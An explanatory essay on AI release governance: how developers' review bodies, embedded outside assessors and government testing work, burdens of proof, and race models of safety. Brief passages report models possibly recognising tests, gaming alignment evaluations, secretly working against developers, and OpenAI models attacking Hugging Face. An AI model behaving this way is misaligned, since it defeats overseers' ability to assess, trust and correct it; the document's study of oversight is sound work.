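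At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and write a report, which other staff criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The policy requires them to tell the board afterwards, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to help choose its directors and keep the company to its mission.

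The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Requiring extra approval makes sense, since any company could use this argument to justify almost anything its competitors are doing. In other cases the policy gives neither body a veto over a release, although a board can always pressure or replace a chief executive.

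The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. If both have to agree before a release, the officer can block it, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer is only an adviser. Outside reviewers may also receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive more than a month after the executives have decided.

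Anthropic's protections for dissent are more detailed. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer, it must also go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

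The formal reporting system covers only violations of the policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability, although the policy didn't require the company to do so. If Anthropic had released the model, an employee who objected on safety grounds would have had no obvious violation to report.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal experts, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee then decides and may accept remaining risks, but the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board could halt a release even if the release was within the company's own risk thresholds.

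On paper, the committee's power to stop a release is the strongest board power at any of the three companies. To use it well, the committee has to learn about a problem before the release, but most of what it knows comes from the executives it oversees. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI also promised that testers' doubts could block a launch.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review a model that may have reached a dangerous level of capability. These bodies include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, but the framework doesn't specify which one makes the final decision. The model can be generally released only if the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate. The framework doesn't describe a role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in individual releases.

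California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly protects safety staff at all three companies. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to the directors every quarter. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may not get this protection.

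### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India. It later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

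Microsoft could have waited for the board or continued testing Bing without GPT-4. Waiting would have delayed learning from real users. It isn't publicly known who at Microsoft approved the test or what safety evidence they had, and no serious harm from the test has come to light. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test. Microsoft released the new Bing more widely in February 2023.

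The joint board evidently couldn't stop a test it didn't know about. A reviewer who has to approve a release needs some practical control over it, such as access rights that engineers can't get without a signature. Otherwise the review depends on every product team, even one in a hurry, remembering to ask for it.

OpenAI's directors seem to have been poorly informed too. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reports that one director learned of the test from an employee after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. In November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had full formal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't use that power without risking the company.

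### Outside assessors move in

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as employee-like and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

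On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

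The fourth, the nonprofit Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. They can read models' unedited reasoning, and they will use at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides whether to grant further access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

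In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a pledge Altman made in September to match Anthropic. He still welcomes the program because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations haven't settled the details.

Limits on what Apollo can publish could hide important findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, but no document mentions the warning and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and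 that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI held back a model because it was dangerous, the public might never see Transluce's results for it. Some of the worst behavior has also appeared in internal models, including the early versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used.

None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop one, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Reporting to the committee may matter more than the public report, because it gives the committee a source of evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's executives. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little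 if companies give the findings no weight in their decisions.

### Government review before release

Federal review before release remains formally voluntary under the June 2 executive order. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. The partners can test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic has also offered computing power for government tests and promised to report significant new ways to get around its safeguards (Anthropic).

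The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. Its researchers don't work for the developer but depend on it for access. If they find a problem, the developer can delay the release, change the safeguards or go ahead.

The government can still use other powers, as it did in June with export controls. These are a clumsy way to stop a release because they restrict foreign users, whether or not those users are the main danger. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a company able to do so might have kept its model available to US citizens.

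There is also no public rule for settling a technical dispute between the government and a developer. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Scores would depend on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's account, the method that led to the June order would score very low for new ability, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, but with a shared scale both sides would have known where they disagreed.

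### Boards and the speed of medical recalls

The effect of who sits on a review body is hard to measure because safe choices leave few records. Medical recalls are an exception, since companies report them to the FDA. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 4,271 of these recalls by 92 publicly traded companies from 2002 to 2013.

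Companies with women on their boards announced recalls for the most dangerous defects 28 days, or 35%, sooner than companies with all-male boards, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. This implies that companies with all-male boards took about 80 days. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* quotes another estimate from the study, that a 10% increase in female representation was associated with recalls 16 days sooner.

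These serious recalls came faster only when the board had at least two women, and the effect grew with three. However, European Pharmaceutical Review's *Female directors are quicker to recall defective medicinal products, finds study* reports that companies with at least one female director announced 120% more recalls for minor defects, which a company can more easily keep from regulators.

Wowak and colleagues interpret the extra minor recalls as a sign that these companies followed the rules more closely. That seems plausible, especially since the serious recalls also came sooner. But a company might announce more recalls because it makes more defective products, and nobody can count the defects that companies never disclosed.

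The study compared each company with itself as its board changed, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as a company's long-standing caution. This comparison can't fully separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. If a company has a scandal, hires a new head of quality and appoints two women to its board in the same year, any of these changes could explain faster recalls afterwards. Wowak and colleagues tested for such problems in several other ways, including checking whether recalls had influenced the choice of directors, but companies didn't appoint directors at random.

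The results also don't show how a board would have sped up a recall. Directors might have questioned managers about a particular defect, or managers might have acted sooner because they expected questions. In the second case, a board could affect safety without overruling anyone.

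## How much proof is required, and from whom

Review bodies often have to decide before the evidence is conclusive, so they need a burden of proof, which is a rule for who loses when nobody can prove their case. The rule can require proof that a system is safe before an organization uses it, or proof that it is dangerous before anyone restricts it.

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would leak. They had hardly any data on how the seals behaved at such temperatures. In a normal flight review, the lack of data would have counted against launching, because the people who wanted to fly had to show that the shuttle was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers,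 later testified that on that night it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching wasn't safe, as quoted by Vice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the engineers' recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

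(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 500 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.1% and there is only enough money for 500 trials. If the company has to prove at 95% confidence that its system is safe, it can't, because even 500 trials without a failure wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 0.6%. It would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If critics have to prove at the same confidence that the system is dangerous, they need at least three failures, because a system exactly at the limit would fail two or more times in about 9% of such tests, which is above the 5% allowed. A system with five times the acceptable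 failure rate would still have a 54% chance of failing fewer than three times.

With the same 500 trials, one rule would therefore keep a safe system off the market, while the other would, more often than not, allow a dangerous system to stay on the market. A manager who knows the rule and the testing budget can work this out before testing starts.

### Four standards of proof

| System | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
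|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The manufacturer must show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | The aircraft can't carry passengers |
| High-risk medical device | The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The manufacturer can't sell it |
| Road vehicle | The government must show a safety defect | The vehicle stays on the road |
| AI model under a company's safety framework | The developer must rule out a dangerous capability or add safeguards | The developer adds safeguards or waits |

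In aviation, "extremely improbable" means that a given catastrophic failure happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators worked this number out from accident records. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit equally among them.

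Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low by flying. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, and 1,000 aircraft flying 10 hours a day would need more than 800 years to log them, so engineers calculate the rate instead. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software fault, the rate rises to one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. The proof therefore depends on the evidence that the failures are independent.

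The amount of proof required also depends on how severe the manufacturer thinks a failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. A major failure is allowed to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

The FDA's "reasonable assurance" standard sets no numerical threshold. Under its regulations, a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for its intended patients. A heart device that kills 5% of patients could pass if the untreated disease kills half of them, while the same risk would rule out a device for back pain. This makes sense for medicine, but it gives the FDA's managers more room for judgment than a fixed target would.

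If a manufacturer refuses to recall a road vehicle, NHTSA has to prove its case in court. A federal appeals court ruled in 1975 that the agency must show a significant number of failures, but doesn't have to identify their engineering cause. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars because it believed their rear brakes locked too easily. It lost in 1987 because the judge found that it hadn't proved the defect. The cars might have been dangerous, but General Motors didn't have to prove that they were safe.

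Some AI safety frameworks have a much more cautious rule on paper. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that need. OpenAI did the same with Astra and announced its precautions the day after reaching that conclusion.

The developer, however, chooses the tests, decides when it has ruled something out and can rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, since it learns from its early attempts to define a danger, but an aircraft manufacturer can't change its own target from one in a billion to one in a million.

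### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to automated cars. Americans were dying in traffic crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take far longer, about 8.8 billion miles if they were as dangerous as human drivers.

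At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the first figure falls to 250 million miles. Waymo passed that in 2026, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June. But its record includes a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. With one fatal crash instead of none, the upper bound is about 4.7 ÷ n, or roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is too high to show that Waymos are safer than average.

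Leaving out that crash because the Waymo didn't cause it would make the comparison unfair, unless the figure for human drivers also left out deaths that the other driver caused. The national average is also an awkward benchmark because it includes rural highways where Waymo doesn't operate.

Software updates make the problem worse. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but a company keeps changing its software, and miles driven on an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the changes didn't introduce a new danger. If only the 50.7 million miles that Waymo added between March and June 2026 counted, then even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would be 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the national average.

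Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers' injury rate. This is the main reason Waymo's injury comparisons are more convincing than anything it could publish about deaths. A regulator that insisted on direct proof about deaths would have to wait for a large fleet to drive on public roads, which is what it was deciding whether to allow.

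### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but, by luck, didn't. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, insulating foam had struck shuttles on at least seven launches, according to ScienceBlog. NASA kept flying. Seven harmless strikes look reassuring, but if they had been the only evidence, the chance that the next strike would destroy a shuttle could still have been as high as 35%. (With so few trials, 3 ÷ n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

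Near misses can also affect people in ways that have little to do with statistics. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or had a problem that luck kept from becoming a disaster. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

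In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to risk damaging its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices.

That could have been reasonable if they had concluded from the near misses that wheels seldom fail. But participants seem to have felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. Someone who narrowly escapes an accident may remember mainly that nothing happened, and the same stated odds feel less threatening the next time.

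Later experiments found a similar effect in decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. The effect reversed when people saw the near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Much of this work comes from the same group of researchers, so it extends the original finding more than it independently confirms it.

Outcome bias, the closely related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, has stronger confirmation. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants, this time with 692 people recruited online and a plan published in advance. In the original, each person rated decisions with both good and bad outcomes, which could have made the purpose obvious, so the new experiment showed good and bad outcomes to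 different people. Participants still rated medical decisions more favorably when the outcome was good.

In a study of NASA that Peter Madsen co-authored, people recognized near misses more often when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. Waymo treated its repeated construction-zone events as warnings and restricted freeway driving.

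### How strong is the evidence for AI releases?

A capability test can show that a model is not yet dangerous only if the model fails it. If a model can't complete any step of a difficult attack, its developer has some reason to think it can't carry out the whole attack. Once the model completes nearly every task, the test has saturated and shows only that the model is at least that capable.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested Mythos 5 before its June release. It gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some involving research, and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes in following complicated instructions and choosing what to measure, and partly on information from Anthropic. METR added that a more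 confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

Anthropic has a similar difficulty. Its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In April, the company had to judge whether Mythos Preview could compress two years of AI progress into one. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

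Anthropic's evidence also included a survey of its staff and examples of how the model fell short of the company's scientists and engineers. Employees probably know better than anyone what the model can do in practice. But they have a financial interest in the company, and outsiders can't easily check their impressions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry relies too heavily on this kind of opaque judgment. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are planning to audit safety claims before companies have made any that are precise enough to audit.

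In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

Anthropic's August report makes a more elaborate case about misalignment. To argue that a severe, pervasive and unknown problem is "very unlikely", it combines experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff designed training to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. Three independent arguments that each make a problem three times less likely would together make it about 27 times less likely. But if all three rely on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, an error in that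 assumption could undermine all of them.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Relying on those limits is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working to remove them.

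Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight, because it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but didn't alter any conclusion.

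Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply, but it had already conceded some of the same points in its report. In the report's list of limitations, the company acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognize tests more often.

Anthropic had given METR broader access by the time METR reported on automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

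Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

The October review suggests that Anthropic could not have proved to METR that its models weren't misaligned, even though METR thought the risk was low. METR could not have proved the models dangerous either. Much of the disagreement about AI releases is about whether developers should have to prove a model is safe before using it, or others should have to prove it is dangerous before anyone can restrict it.

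### The cost of waiting

The main argument against demanding strict proof is that people can be harmed while they wait for a useful system. In medicine, researchers can sometimes measure that harm.

Edwards Lifesciences developed a replacement heart valve that doctors insert through an artery, without opening the chest. In 2007 it went on sale in Europe, where a manufacturer didn't have to run a controlled trial showing that such a device helped patients. The FDA wanted a randomized trial first. *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon et al., 2010) reported the results for 358 people who were too ill for an ordinary operation. After a year, 30.7% of those assigned the valve had died, compared with 50.7% of those assigned standard treatment.

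The FDA approved the valve in November 2011, about four years after Europe and 13 months after the journal published the trial. For every 1,000 patients like those in the trial who did not get the valve, about 200 more would have died within a year than if they had received it. The device industry and some members of Congress were complaining at the time that American patients waited too long for new devices, and this case supported their complaint. The FDA later extended the approval to healthier patients.

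It would be wrong to blame the FDA's caution for all the deaths in those four years. Nobody knew in 2007 how much the valve helped, and the trial that showed this took place because the FDA required it. The valve also carried serious risks. In the first 30 days, 5.0% of patients who got it had a major stroke, compared with 1.1% of the others. The 13 months the FDA took after the results came out are harder to defend, although it still had to review the full data and hold an advisory panel.

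Another device shows why the FDA doesn't simply follow Europe. Medtronic made a catheter that treats high blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys, and sold it in Europe while an American trial was still under way. Early studies had found large drops in blood pressure. *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt et al., 2014) then compared the treatment with a sham procedure in 535 patients. Blood pressure fell by about 14 points with the real treatment and 12 with the sham, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA approved an improved version in 2023, after further trials.

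A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting for a trial. Take an invented device that would save 200 lives a year if it works and cost 300 if it is harmful, and suppose doctors think there is a 70% chance that it works. Using it immediately would save an expected 50 lives a year:

0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = 50

Waiting a year for a trial to settle the question would mean losing those 50 lives. Afterwards, doctors would use the device only if it worked, which would save an expected 140 lives a year instead of 50. The extra 90 lives saved each year would make up for that loss in about seven months.

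If earlier studies had already made it 95% likely that the device works, waiting another year would lose an expected 175 lives and save only 15 a year afterwards. It would take almost 12 years to make up for the delay. This assumes that doctors would learn nothing from using the device in the meantime. If they could detect harm quickly and stop, there would be even less reason to wait, so the FDA sometimes approves a device on the condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it, as it did with the heart valve.

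## Commercial, political and legal pressure on the decision

A company that waits for better evidence gives its rivals time to catch up. Boeing resisted simulator training for the 737 MAX partly because airlines could buy an Airbus instead. AI developers have similar worries about their competitors.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when developers racing to build the first very powerful AI can get ahead by being less careful. The model also fits any other technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

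### Two teams in a race

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

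Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1. B could then win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5. So A has to give up safety until B no longer gains by overtaking it. A reaches that point at 0.8, where B's choices are worth about the same:

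- B lets A win: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- B overtakes A by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4: almost 0.4

A wins with a 20% risk of disaster. It would also have won if both teams had been completely safe, so the extra risk doesn't change who wins.

The leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Here e measures how much the teams mind losing. If e doubled from 0.5 to 1, A's safety would fall to 0.4 and the risk would rise to 60%. If e stayed at 0.5 but A led by only 0.1, the risk would be 80%.

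### More teams and more information

Teams may also have to choose without knowing how capable anyone is, themselves included. Let μ be the highest possible capability, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins 1/n of the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

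s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, or s = μ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the other cases give these risks, again with μ = 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
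| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In all these cases, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams care more about losing. More surprisingly, it is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take them too.

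Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The result about information is awkward for AI policy, since AI companies publish their models' test scores and safety advocates generally want them to publish more. But the model covers only information about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

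### When cheaper safety pays for more performance

A model by Robert Trager and four co-authors shows why better safety research may not relieve the competitive pressure on developers, even though it lets a developer be careful without falling so far behind. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the idea, which economists call risk compensation.

Suppose a developer can build a system with a performance of 80 and a 10% risk of disaster, or one with a performance of 90 and a 20% risk. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. The developer could keep its performance at 80 and cut the risk to 5%, or move up to 90 and accept the same 10% risk as before. If it expects its rivals to move up, it will probably do so too, and the breakthrough will not have made anyone safer.

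People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may also take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Under competition, extra risk-taking can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement. It could even raise total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

The exception is a developer that has no more performance to gain. If the highest performance anyone can build is 90, a reckless developer is already at 90, and the same breakthrough cuts its risk from 20% to 10%. So a small improvement in safety may do more good at a reckless company than at a moderately careful one, which can still trade it for performance. The careful company's total risk may not fall until safety becomes very easy to achieve.

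With Fable 5, new classifiers let Anthropic sell abilities that it had withheld from the public two months earlier. It used part of the gain in safety to serve more customers. That isn't necessarily bad, since people benefit from the more capable system, but it means that better safeguards don't automatically reduce risk.

### What the models leave out

In both models, safety is only a disadvantage to a developer. Some real customers will pay for safety, which is why carmakers advertise crash-test results. The models also include no courts or regulators. The race in them has a single winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from small accidents.

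In the race model, a disaster also hurts every team equally. That may be right for a catastrophe, but smaller failures mostly hurt the company responsible. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI lost weeks of research time and its rivals didn't, so the company had a selfish reason to be more careful.

UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which extra competitors again lead each company to spend more on speed and less on safety. But if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Companies may also keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad on average, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they raced.

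The model gives less support to limits on computing power. If there are only a few competitors, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can then put more into both safety and capability.

Rivals don't always race to use a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between countries, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country isn't very capable, the lagging country will wait until it has caught up with the leader before using the technology.

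### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The race model suggests that a company will struggle to keep a safety promise that its rivals haven't made. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise of this kind. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026.

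Anthropic's main reason followed the same logic as the model. It argued that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests alone that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Federal policy had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections,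 such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also had an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

The new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
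- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and will delay if it needs to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way, since it can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The new policy is weak in the model's most dangerous case, a close race against careless rivals, because none of these promises would require Anthropic to delay then.

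According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some went further and decided that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

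Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to see it more favorably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In the original version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that the change didn't weaken any protection already in place.

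They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

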